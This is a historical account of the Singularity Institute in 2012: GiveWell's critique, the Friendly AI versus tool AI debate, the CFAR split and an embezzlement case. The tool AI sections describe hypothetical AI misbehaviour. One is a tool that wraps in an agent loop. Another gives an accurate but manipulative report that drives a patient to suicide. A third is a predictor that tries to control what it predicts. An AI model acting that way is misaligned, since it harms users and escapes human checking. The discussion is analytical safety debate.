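# The Singularity Institute in 2012: Karnofsky's critique, the separation of CFAR and the sale of the Singularity Summit

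## The Singularity Institute before May 2012

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American charity concerned with the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute to donors. Within nine months the Institute had moved its courses in rational thinking into a separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Some of this was under way before Karnofsky wrote, so judging what his critique caused requires knowing the earlier history.

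### From building an AI to making one safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, founded the Institute in July 2000 with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. "Singularity" in the name meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, which Yudkowsky wanted to bring about quickly. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time, until it passed human ability. Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target but preferred 2005. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and wanted AI to arrive first.

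When the Institute gained charitable tax status in 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI itself. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology by outsiders, the Institute launched Flare, a programming language for the project, in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003.

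Safety was an early concern at the institute. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described the design features that a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI would need. But he later wrote that he had not yet believed the project could end in disaster. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated the change to late 2002, when he realised that his 1997 AI proposals, so far as they were coherent at all, would have killed people. Until then he had assumed that if humanity survived to reach the Singularity, the result would be too intelligent to go wrong. Afterwards he held that nobody should build such a system before knowing how to make it safe.

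This is one man's recollection six years later, and the Institute's public descriptions of itself changed more slowly. *The Singularity Institute* (2004), a post on Nicolas Nova's website, quoted the charity's description of itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". Until 2007, the Institute's tax forms gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2010, they described its purpose as developing the theory of safe self-improving AI and improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology more generally. The Institute had not given up the idea of building such an AI. According to Karnofsky's notes of a February 2011 interview, its staff were still laying the groundwork for a team that would do so.

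Meanwhile, most of the work was writing and bringing people together. The Institute moved from Georgia to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and that winter the investor Peter Thiel began matching donations to it. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning, known as the Sequences, and in 2009 started LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of them. The same year, the Institute began hosting visiting fellows, who worked alongside the staff for a few months. The Summit, held every year from 2006, drew more than 900 people to New York in October 2011. Louie Helm (2011), the Institute's director of development, listed the Summit in a fundraising post with two newer programs, a one-week "Rationality Minicamp" and a ten-week "Rationality Boot Camp".

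The Singularity Institute produced little research by comparison. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) named six "foundational publications" from ten years of work, including *Creating Friendly AI* and a 2010 paper on decision theory. In the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser, by then its director, wrote that for twelve years it had "largely focused on movement-building".

*A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute* (2011), a December staff update, listed seven staff, annual payroll costs of about $350,000 and roughly $500,000 in the bank. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show that revenue rose from $914,898 in 2010 to $946,356 in 2011. Spending rose much faster, from $644,669 to $955,744, turning a surplus of about $270,000 into a loss of about $9,000. Donations made up 70 per cent of the 2011 income. In *SIAI—An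 Examination*, an outsider's review of the earlier filings, Brandon Reinhart (2011) found a few large donors where he had expected many small ones. In 2007, three people, including Thiel, gave a total of $323,000.

### The argument for Friendly AI

The case that persuaded those donors appears in pieces across the Institute's plan, Yudkowsky's essays and the 2011 interview. Put in order, it runs like this:

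1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible. In the sense that Karnofsky gave the term in 2012, an AGI is a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.
2. It could arrive suddenly. Once machines are better than people at designing AI, they can improve their own design, and the improved machines can do so again. The Institute called the resulting rapid growth in ability an intelligence explosion.
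3. An AGI will pursue the goals its builders actually gave it, whatever they meant to give it. A utility function is one way to write goals down: it is a rule that scores outcomes, and designers may build a system to maximise the score. More intelligence makes the system better at finding high-scoring outcomes but gives it no reason to change the rule.
4. Very few such rules give their highest scores to a world that people would want. A powerful system maximising one of the others would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.
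5. People may be unable to correct the mistake afterwards, because the system would by then be more capable than they are. The goals therefore have to be right at the start, and they have to stay the same while the system rewrites its own code.
6. Somebody must therefore work out how to do this before anyone builds an AGI. The Institute's name for an AGI whose goals are compatible with what humans want was Friendly AI, and it called the research meant to make one possible Friendliness theory.

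The steps were not equally well supported. The plan supported the second with one conditional sentence, that self-improvement "could quickly lead to vastly more intelligent agents", and listed detailed models of an intelligence explosion as future work. The third step assumes a system that acts on its scores, and this assumption became the centre of the technical dispute in 2012.

The sixth had already met an objection in the comments under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a cautious group would come second. Another commenter replied that arriving sooner is pointless unless the plan leads somewhere good. That gives a group a reason not to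 rush, but its theory would still come too late if a careless rival finished first. Neither the essay nor the reply offered a way to prevent that. Legg's first point, about theory without a design, went largely unanswered, though the commenter conceded that thinking about AGI designs might teach something useful.

### New leadership and the 2011 plan

Michael Vassar, the Institute's president since 2009, left after the October 2011 Summit to help found a medical company, and formally gave up the post in January 2012. Luke Muehlhauser took over running the organisation. He had started as an intern in April 2011, and the Institute hired him that September and made him Executive Director in November.

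The strategic plan came shortly before his appointment. The Institute published it on 26 August 2011 with an opening letter from Vassar. The plan set out three strategies: solving open problems in Friendly AI theory, recruiting people and money, and improving the organisation itself. For the third, which was the most concrete, the Institute undertook to follow the guidelines of Charity Navigator, a charity rating service, publish audited accounts and a conflict-of-interest policy, expand to five independent board members, and have employees keep work logs that the board could read. Some of these commitments had an obvious motive, since the Institute had lost money to theft in 2009.

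*Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011) called for "a new organization" to take over rationality training so that the Institute could concentrate on Friendly AI research. The plan came almost nine months before Karnofsky's critique, so the critique cannot have been the origin of CFAR. The plan treated the Summit as a growing source of funds and a way to spread the message, and proposed to expand it abroad. In the LessWrong discussion of the plan, a reader asked why, if the Institute was giving up the training in order to focus, it should not give up the Summit too.

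The plan also listed what the Institute would do if yearly fundraising grew by $500,000: hire two more full-time researchers, run a two-week summer programme for mathematically gifted students, offer prizes for solving important problems, and hold research workshops. The plan gave no separate cost for any of these.

Muehlhauser also introduced monthly progress reports. The first, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), whose title now carries the organisation's later name, opened with a complaint he often heard from supporters, "what exactly are they doing these days?" He conceded that the Institute had communicated badly. The report then listed about twenty items, including a new donor database, a treasurer from outside the staff, and planning for the "Rationality Org", which became CFAR. Muehlhauser cited "branding confusion" between AI research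 and rationality teaching as a reason for the split.

The second, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012), described dozens of hours of staff discussion about strategy, a first trial hire for the training organisation, and four new research associates, including Paul Christiano. It also announced a smaller fellows programme, with one or two visitors at a time. Donors could now see where staff time went, but the quality of the research was harder to judge because most of the research entries recorded continued work on papers that had not yet appeared.

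### GiveWell's interest

Karnofsky had known about the Institute for years by then. He and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities whose programmes were proven, cost-effective and able to expand. That year he met Vassar, the Institute researcher Carl Shulman and others who argued to him that risks from AI were important. He described his first reaction years later in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a memo for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. He found the subject fascinating and thought it deserved more attention, but he felt unqualified to judge the arguments. He took the lack of support from relevant experts as a sign that good counterarguments existed.

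Readers kept asking what GiveWell thought of donating to the Institute, and in June 2010 Karnofsky answered in a short GiveWell post, *Singularity Summit* (2010). He believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and regretted that many people laughed the subject off. He did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors, but he was open to changing his mind and planned to attend that year's Summit.

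Commenters on the post disagreed about very small probabilities. Nick Beckstead compared giving to such a charity with voting in an American presidential election, which can be reasonable even though one vote in a swing state has perhaps a one in ten million chance of deciding the result. If a donor had the same chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the expected reduction in risk would be one in a billion. With seven billion people alive, that is about seven lives, not counting future generations.

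Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic. He wrote that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but he had no grounds for any figure. He called this "Pascal's Mugging", a term from Yudkowsky's circle for a demand made persuasive by attaching a vast payoff to a claim nobody can assess. Beckstead answered that a person may be unable to name a probability and still be confident that it lies above some floor. That is often true, but it supports giving to this particular charity only if there is a reason to set a floor for it, and Karnofsky said he found the arguments for the charities he had seen "very uncompelling".

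The February 2011 interview moved the discussion from probabilities to the Institute itself. Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows programme, and colleagues went through the Institute's projects and costs. They estimated yearly spending at around $500,000 and recent income at $500,000 to $700,000, well below what the filing for 2010 shows; the notes describe the figures as rough estimates. When asked whether more money would mean more activity, they said they had no immediate plans for extra money, though a project to build a Friendly AI might one day need several million dollars a year.

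Karnofsky told the institute's staff that he accepted many of their most controversial premises, including that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk. He doubted that their specific work would help, and wanted evidence of unusual ability, such as patents, publications or commercial products. The staff pointed to Thiel and to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as serious supporters, and replied that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI could be dangerous. Karnofsky suggested harmless products such as translation or speech recognition software. He and the staff both rejected the argument that a minute chance of success was enough to justify a donation.

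In February or March 2011, GiveWell began to consider GiveWell Labs, a project open to any kind of charity, including those it could not assess by its usual criteria. It announced the project that September. Karnofsky recalled that the project was probably one reason he looked harder at the Institute in 2011, along with a growing number of questions from donors. In spring 2011 he also corresponded with Tallinn about the Institute's technical case.

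In January 2012 a reader asked Karnofsky under the old Summit post whether his view had changed. Karnofsky replied that he still endorsed all three of his points. He added that representatives of the Institute had since implied that it could use more money after all, but had shown no interest in explaining to him how. The list of projects in the August plan was a partial answer, but it gave only a single sum, and GiveWell normally asked charities for much more than that.

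## The dispute over Friendly AI and tool AI, May to August 2012

Karnofsky published his full answer to donors, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. He wrote that donors would probably do more for the Institute's mission by withholding money than by giving it. He thought the Institute's arguments were wrong as well as poorly made, and that acting on them would make an AI catastrophe more likely. In a separate part of the post, he criticised the Institute as an organisation. GiveWell supported the decision not to recommend the Institute, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments.

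Karnofsky thanked nine people for commenting on a draft, including Beckstead, Hassenfeld and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, also read a draft before the debate began and told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He counted the argument about tool AI, the main technical point, among those the Institute had not clearly addressed. Karnofsky could not promise to read every comment, but offered to read up to 50,000 words of reply if Muehlhauser or a majority of the board authorised it.

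### Three objections

Karnofsky began by supposing that the Institute had built an AGI, written a formal argument that its utility function was Friendly, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument. He put the chance of disaster at more than 90 per cent if somebody then switched the machine on, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this plan allowed no trial run.

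He quoted Wei Dai, a commenter on LessWrong, who had compared the problem with cryptography. Cryptographers sometimes prove that a scheme is secure and later find a mistake in the proof or a gap in their definition of security. Karnofsky thought the danger was greater with AGI. The programmers might formalise their values correctly and then discover that those values led to catastrophe. Or the AGI might have good goals but a faulty model of the world, and the fault might appear only after it had changed its surroundings. By the Institute's own reasoning, a small error in any of these could be fatal.

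His next objection was that the Institute had ignored a safer kind of system, which he called a tool.

The last was that too many things had to be true at once for Friendliness theory to matter. Specialised programs already outdid people at some tasks, and the list was growing steadily. Long before anyone built an AGI, such programs might transform the world or become so useful in research that they made earlier theory obsolete. Intelligence and Friendliness might also prove impossible to separate in practice. For example, as far as Karnofsky could tell, the only way to judge the intelligence of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was to see whether it helped people. He thought it over 90 per cent likely that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

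Amodei had raised a similar doubt a year earlier, in the phone call that opened Karnofsky and Tallinn's published exchange (2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). Tallinn compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that the actions associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off.

The two 90 per cent estimates are compatible because the estimate of disaster applies only if somebody carries out the Institute's plan. Karnofsky thought the Institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would be harmful.

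Tallinn had already used Karnofsky's argument about combined conditions against him. Tallinn wrote that for the Institute's work to be worthless, the first AGI would almost certainly have to be a tool, it would have to have no side effects, and nobody could use it to build a more dangerous kind. He gave that combination less than a 10 per cent chance, and probably less than 1 per cent. Karnofsky replied that tools were only part of his case, since he thought specialised AI would probably overtake the Institute's work before any AGI existed. He added that anyone can rephrase a prediction as a long list of conditions. This is true, but it also weakens his own objection, because his low estimate of the Institute's relevance relied on a similar list.

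### Tools and agents

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool shows the calculation to a person, including the likely consequences of the action and other options that scored well.

His example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and try again. Tricking the user would serve no purpose, because the program is not built to get anyone to follow the route. If engineers connected the same calculation to a car's steering, the result would be an agent.

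In May 2011 Karnofsky had sent Tallinn some pseudo-code, an informal outline of a program, for a "Google Maps AGI". It worked as follows:

1. Interpret the user's request and turn it into a scoring rule, *U*.
2. For each possible action *a*, use a fixed set of data *D* to predict the outcome, *f*(*a*, *D*).
3. Score the outcome, *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)), and remember the action with the highest score so far.
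4. Report that action, with predictions that the user can explore.

Karnofsky believed that only the prediction function, *f*, had to do something that existing people and computers could not. He expected researchers to work out how humans make predictions and then run the same method on better hardware. He asked Tallinn which part of the program was dangerous.

Tallinn chose the prediction function. He compared it to a rug under which Karnofsky had swept all the potential problems. He asked what would guarantee that a program facing a very hard question, such as a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, would cause no harmful side effects while trying to answer it. Karnofsky saw prediction as an ordinary calculation. People can imagine the results of an action without performing it, and he saw no reason why a computer could not do the same.

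Tallinn also pointed out that someone could easily turn the tool into an agent. A short "master" program could repeatedly ask the tool which data to send over the internet to achieve some goal, and then send it. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work, and that the tool would be "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its owner get whatever the owner wanted. But he thought a greedy or malicious owner would ignore research on Friendliness anyway, so his proposal addressed only the danger of machines with the wrong goals.

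Karnofsky made a stronger case for tools in his 2012 post. He argued that people should expect an AGI to be a tool by default, because almost all existing software could run as one. He also argued that a tool AGI might help researchers so much with Friendliness that all the earlier theory would be redundant.

Karnofsky answered some likely objections in advance. One was that an AI able to improve itself must be an agent. He suggested letting a tool go through a fixed number of improvements and then stop. Another was that a tool would act to gather data. He said that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more. Some people had also told him that others would build agents anyway in a race for power. He thought that anyone reckless enough to do this would not slow down to use Friendliness theory, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them.

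### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012) answered in June with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, to which Muehlhauser and Shulman contributed. The reply dealt only with tool AI and made four related points.

He first denied that tools would make the Institute's work useless. In his view, a Friendly AI specialist can look at the mathematics of a design and see what it would do in the real world. A tool AGI would need a model of the world and a way to identify its user within that model, just as an agent would. Giving up self-modification would remove some of the work, but he would still hire almost the same team.

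His second point was that tools have hidden dangers. He found four parts of Karnofsky's pseudo-code that nobody had explained: how the program understands what the user wants, how it predicts consequences, how it finds a good plan without checking every possible action, and how it explains the plan.

Finding a plan is hard even where prediction is easy. Anyone can work out what a sequence of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, but there are far too many sequences to try them all. Mathematicians and programmers needed about thirty years to find a method that solves any cube in at most 20 moves. Yudkowsky argued that a program able to outdo people at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code, rather than just run a human method of prediction on faster hardware.

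Explaining the plan may be just as hard. If a chess program recommends a move, the full explanation for the move may be a search through billions of positions. If a tool recommends a molecule as a cure for cancer, people may be unable to check the claim. A designer might therefore instruct the tool to prefer plans and reports that people understand, but then the tool has to predict how its words will affect people.

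To illustrate what could follow, Yudkowsky used an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the disease is incurable and that death is near and certain. The patient despairs and dies by suicide. The report was accurate, and it led to the disease being eliminated at no cost. Scoring only the final outcome would not solve the problem, because the tool could then give a false report that led the user to do whatever scored well.

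The example assumes a program that chooses its report by predicting the reader's reaction. Karnofsky's tool instead scores the actions it describes, and a fixed routine displays the result. This works for Google Maps because its programmers knew beforehand that users would want a line on a map. The underlying disagreement was whether a fixed routine could also explain a plan for curing cancer. If it could not, the program would have to choose words for their effect on people, which is already a way of acting on the world. Yudkowsky gave good reasons to doubt that a fixed routine would be enough, but he did not show that it was impossible. He also admitted that he had made little progress in specifying what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions, and Karnofsky's proposal depended on that gain.

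Third, he argued that the Institute had not been negligent in overlooking tool AI, and named prominent researchers, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who had not seen it as the obvious answer. He also disputed the claim that software normally advises people, noting that computers reallocate memory without the user's approval, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds. These examples badly weaken Karnofsky's argument from existing software, though Karnofsky could still say that programmers could add a display if they wanted one.

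Finally, Yudkowsky argued that comparing designs in this way was a job for full-time specialists. He also asked how Karnofsky could know that 100 of the best experts would fail. Human values are complicated but finite, he wrote, and he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for wrong guesses. The challenge was fair, since Karnofsky had barely supported his figure. But it did not change the fact that people in Karnofsky's scenario would get no second guess, which was what made the scenario frightening.

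Some commenters complained that Yudkowsky had answered a stronger claim than Karnofsky had made. One wrote that Karnofsky had only asked the Institute to investigate tools as a possibly safer approach. This commenter argued that the Institute should not refuse just because other researchers had not thought of tools, since most of them had not thought of Friendly AI either. The commenter also noted that Google Maps had none of the faults Yudkowsky described. Another replied that the real Google Maps was irrelevant to a discussion of AGI.

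The complaint is right about Yudkowsky's list of researchers, which explained the Institute's silence without showing that tools were a bad idea. It is less fair to the rest of his reply. Karnofsky had also written that tools should be the default expectation and could make Friendliness theory redundant, and Yudkowsky's arguments about planning and explanation are relevant to those claims.

### Muehlhauser's answers

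Muehlhauser (2012) answered the whole post on 10 July in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and gave further reasons why it might fail. For example, an AI's values could change for the worse as it revised its picture of the world, or the whole idea could be incoherent. But he thought that failing to try would almost certainly lead to an unfriendly AI. The danger of Friendly AI was therefore an objection to the Institute only if something safer was available. Tool AI was the only alternative Karnofsky had named, so the objection depended on the argument for tool AI.

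Karnofsky disagreed, replying in the comments that somebody might find another safe approach, perhaps with the help of future technology, and that the Institute was promoting a particular approach he considered dangerous. His reply preserves the objection, but donors cannot compare the Institute's plan with an alternative that nobody has described.

Muehlhauser also wrote that tools could not be a complete answer, because agents are powerful and people have an incentive to build them. Even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. He acknowledged that Karnofsky had not claimed otherwise. Such a team would also be a problem for the Institute's own plan, as Legg had pointed out in 2008. Muehlhauser answered that a Friendly AI could prevent other catastrophes. This would require the careful group to finish first.

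He answered the charge that the Institute relied on an unlikely chain of events by arguing that concern about AI did not require an intelligence explosion. He said machines would eventually do most tasks, because people can copy and modify them easily, but would not necessarily do what people want. Research could improve the odds that they would, and it should start early because it might take a long time.

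Change could also come quickly without self-improvement. If computers became powerful enough long before anyone wrote the right software, the world might go from one autonomous AI to ten billion as fast as people could copy the program. Muehlhauser called this a "computing overhang".

This broader argument needs fewer assumptions than the one Karnofsky attacked, but it gives less support to any particular research. Muehlhauser addressed this weakness by describing the Institute's proposed team as experts who would work out which research was likely to remain relevant. Karnofsky answered that a wider mission required stronger evidence that the organisation was exceptional.

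### The exchange about AIXI

The most precise part of the debate was in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, where Karnofsky wanted to test his idea on an exact design. He chose AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI starts from every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so one ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. AIXI uses these weighted programs to predict what it would observe after each possible action, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could do the full calculation, so Karnofsky assumed somebody had found an efficient approximation.

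Karnofsky proposed to compute AIXI's best policy, its plan of action for every situation, without carrying it out. A fixed routine would print the policy in readable form, and another would answer questions about its effects. The programmers would inspect the results and change the scoring rule if the policy looked dangerous. Once it looked safe, they would implement it by other means, and they would automate more of the process only after many good results. He argued that this was better than developing a theory of Friendliness beforehand, because people could learn from experiments.

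Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not represent the kind of goal Karnofsky had in mind, because it scores only its own sensory inputs, one of which is the reward. A programmer can change AIXI's equation to reward any pattern in those inputs, but cannot make the equation refer to something in the outside world, such as a cured patient.

He illustrated the gap with the Game of Life, a simple simulated universe of cells on a grid in which some patterns, called gliders, travel. Nobody knew how to specify a program, even one with unlimited computing power, that would try to make gliders if it also had to discover for itself what its universe was made of.

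Printing AIXI's policy would not help much either. Its predictions come from a vast mixture of programs, which might represent the world as atoms, as cells on a grid or in some way no person would recognise. Its plans are just sequences of outputs.

Questions about effects raise another difficulty, because every action has countless consequences and people want to hear only about those that matter to them. Yudkowsky imagined a plan that would rescue his grandmother from a burning house but destroy her music collection. A program that did not know she valued the music might not mention its loss.

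Karnofsky answered that he had chosen AIXI for its precision and was not recommending it. He accepted that the problems sounded hard, but said that ordinary software developers had repeatedly solved similar ones. His example was Google Maps, which also has limited inputs and calculates in ways its users cannot follow, yet makes useful predictions about real roads and displays them clearly. Developers had achieved this by testing and revising programs, and he asked why it should suddenly become easier to prove a program safe before running it.

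Yudkowsky thought the comparison with Google Maps was misleading. It was far simpler than a human brain, and he said nobody had ever produced AI by gradually generalising ordinary software. Even the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and it would be hard to discover why it recommended a film. He planned to keep parts of a Friendly AI understandable to its programmers, but expected this to be perhaps 30 per cent of the total difficulty.

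Karnofsky granted that an AGI might require a very different kind of programming, but he did not see why that favoured proof over inspection. He asked for examples of existing algorithms that had needed something like proof in advance. A commenter suggested cryptographic software and the space shuttle's navigation code. These examples show that developers sometimes rely on careful checking before use, but another commenter pointed out, as Wei Dai had earlier, that cryptographic systems can still fail after experts have checked their proofs.

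A later commenter argued that AIXI was easier to inspect than Yudkowsky had said. Programmers could sample the futures it expected, study the programs behind them and reject any they could not understand. This might make the predictions clearer, but AIXI would still be scoring its inputs. Yudkowsky had shown that Karnofsky's procedure would not work on AIXI as Hutter defined it, but it remained open whether the procedure could work on another design.

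### What became of tool AI

People continued to discuss tool AI and the objections to it after the exchange. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on Gwern.net, credits Karnofsky with introducing the concept. It adds that changing the world can make questions about it easier to answer, so a system rewarded for accurate predictions might try to simplify or control whatever it had to predict.

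AI developers trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text instead of writing a general prediction algorithm by hand, as Karnofsky had imagined they would. The resulting language models produce text, and the software around them determines whether a person reads it or a computer acts on it. ChatGPT mostly answered questions when OpenAI released it in 2022, which fits Karnofsky's expectation that general systems would start out as tools.

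Developers soon turned such models into agents by running them in a loop. The model proposes an action, another program carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. This is close to the master program that Tallinn described in 2011. Companies now sell agents that write software and use websites, and many can take a long series of actions without human approval. Muehlhauser's prediction about incentives has held up well. Karnofsky was too optimistic when he told Tallinn that people would not connect a tool to an acting system until they were very confident that it was safe.

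The spread of agents has also revived interest in systems that do not act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain data and another would use them to answer questions, and both would account for uncertainty. Karnofsky's tool searches for the action that best achieves a user's goal, whereas a Scientist AI would estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Bengio and colleagues suggested using it for research and as a guardrail to judge whether an agent's proposed action was too dangerous to allow. Tallinn's objection still applies, because anyone free to question such a system repeatedly could build an agent around it.

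## The dispute over the organisation, and the separation of CFAR

In the second half of his post, Karnofsky asked whether the Institute was an organisation worth betting on. It had no proven programme of the kind GiveWell usually looked for, so Karnofsky wrote that he had to weigh its people's competence heavily, and he admitted that this might look personal. He relied only on public information. Muehlhauser had already accepted much of this part when he read the draft, and in July he answered each charge.

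### The charges and the replies

Karnofsky had read most of what the Institute had published without finding a clear answer to his three objections. Raising awareness of AI risk was one of the Institute's main aims, so he counted its weak arguments as evidence against its general competence. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser agreed that the arguments were often vague. He quoted the writer Chris Hallquist, who had tried to summarise one of Yudkowsky's debates and found too many gaps to fill. Muehlhauser blamed a shortage of money and of capable people willing to work for a charity's salary. He also thought that the Sequences and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about reasoning, had drawn more attention to AI risk than careful academic papers would have. That may be true, but readers drawn in by the fiction would then have met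 the same vague arguments.

Karnofsky also expected claims this important, if well argued, to have won more impressive supporters. People had pointed him to Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he knew of no public statement in which either agreed with the Institute's specific views. From their talks at the Summit, he gathered that they disagreed: Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil expected safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Muehlhauser said the criticism was generally true and that, as far as he knew, the Institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He was more encouraged that the leading AI textbook gave several pages to AI risk and Friendly AI.

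Karnofsky (2011) had already raised the complaint about tests in the February 2011 interview, when he urged staff to build something useful that outsiders could judge. He now wrote that the Institute had passed up chances to test itself, and that its new plan and monthly reports still contained few measurable goals. His examples were "design a new website" and "publish more papers". Muehlhauser replied that commercial products would distract from the mission, and that a forecast about the next thirty years cannot be checked quickly. But he conceded that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, worked on similar questions and had many peer-reviewed publications. This weakens his defence, because the Institute could also have submitted its work for peer review.

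The sharpest disagreement was about rationality. Karnofsky thought that the Institute's staff and supporters believed themselves unusually rational without good evidence. He had enjoyed the Sequences, but compared them to good essays on what makes a great basketball player, which would not show that the writer could play. He thought the best evidence of superior rationality would be outstanding achievements, or wealth and power. He also thought the belief was already doing harm. People who blame disagreement on others' poor reasoning, he argued, have little reason to re-examine their own arguments and tend to hire people who agree with them.

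Muehlhauser answered that rationality predicts success only weakly, citing work by the psychologist Keith Stanovich. He joked that inheriting a billion dollars was a more reliable route. Karnofsky replied in the comments that he believed rationality was a strong predictor of success among people with a good education and no pressing needs, such as most of the Institute's supporters. Muehlhauser said that the studies had looked at privileged Westerners, and wondered whether Karnofsky meant something different by "rationality".

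One commenter suggested that he did. Psychologists' tests mostly measure whether people avoid well-known errors, such as letting the spin of a wheel affect their guess at how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Few people fail in life because of such errors. The tests may miss the habits that do hold people back, and if so, a weak correlation with test scores does not answer Karnofsky. Muehlhauser's argument also could not provide the positive evidence Karnofsky had asked for. Muehlhauser did concede that he and the other staff had often overestimated their own rationality, and that the Institute's leaders had often been "pretty irrational" about developing the organisation.

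Karnofsky's fifth charge was that the Institute's activities had little to do with its goals. The Institute wanted to develop Friendliness theory, but its core staff seemed to spend more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, and Yudkowsky was planning popular books. Muehlhauser said that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and exceptional mathematicians who cared about AI risk, and that the Institute had to build a movement to get either. Karnofsky had anticipated this argument, writing that if the Institute's main activity was spreading rationality to win support, it became even more important to test whether its views really came from superior rationality.

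### The theft

Two former employees had stolen $118,803 from the Institute. Karnofsky compared the loss with the 2009 budget of $541,080; it was equal to about 22 per cent of that sum. He thought a theft that large in such a small organisation showed a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both, and he had found no satisfactory public account of what had happened.

According to *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, the Institute had won court judgments earlier in 2012 ordering both people to repay everything, and had recovered several thousand dollars. It had also merged its bank accounts to have fewer to watch. At least three staff members now checked them regularly, as did a treasurer who was on neither the staff nor the board.

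Yudkowsky added in the comments that the board had expected disclosure to reduce donations but had gone ahead because its members felt they owed donors honesty. He had also read that embezzlers often steal from several charities before one reports them. A reader replied that partial disclosure had probably made the damage worse, because outsiders had to guess at the details.

Another reader had told a friend studying accounting about the theft. The friend looked for an outside audit of the Institute's accounts, found none, and said he would never give to a charity without one. Muehlhauser replied that an outside accountant prepared the tax forms, that the Institute was interviewing bookkeepers, and that an audit would have to wait until the books were in order. He added that California required an audit only when a charity's donations reached $2 million a year. This was a fair account of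 the law, but the Institute had promised audited accounts in its August 2011 plan. Almost a year later, a free audit was about number 27 on Muehlhauser's list of urgent tasks.

### Money or management

In a comment under the original post, Muehlhauser compared the Institute before September 2011, when it hired him and Louie Helm, with its state in May 2012. Besides the strategic plan, the donor database and the monthly reports, he listed these changes:

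- He met regularly with each member of staff and monitored every project, and staff shared their work logs with him.
- The Institute tracked what its large projects cost. Before, it had done this for almost nothing except the 2011 Summit.
- It was working with its accountant, whose recommendations it had previously ignored.
- It outsourced most work to collaborators elsewhere, so that staff could concentrate on what only they could do.
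- It had commissioned the philosopher Rachael Briggs to write up its work on decision theory for a leading journal.
- It expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all earlier years together.

He claimed only that the Institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". Every change on the list was complete or in progress when Karnofsky published his post, so the post cannot have prompted them, although donors had been asking similar questions for some time.

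Yudkowsky commented that the Institute could not have made the improvements without more money than it had received in earlier years. He argued that if donors had waited for reform before giving, there would have been no reform. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, saying that the donor database, the plan, the work logs and the closer monitoring of the bank accounts had cost very little. He added that better bookkeeping and research papers cost less than some things the Institute had already paid for, such as flats in Berkeley for visiting fellows.

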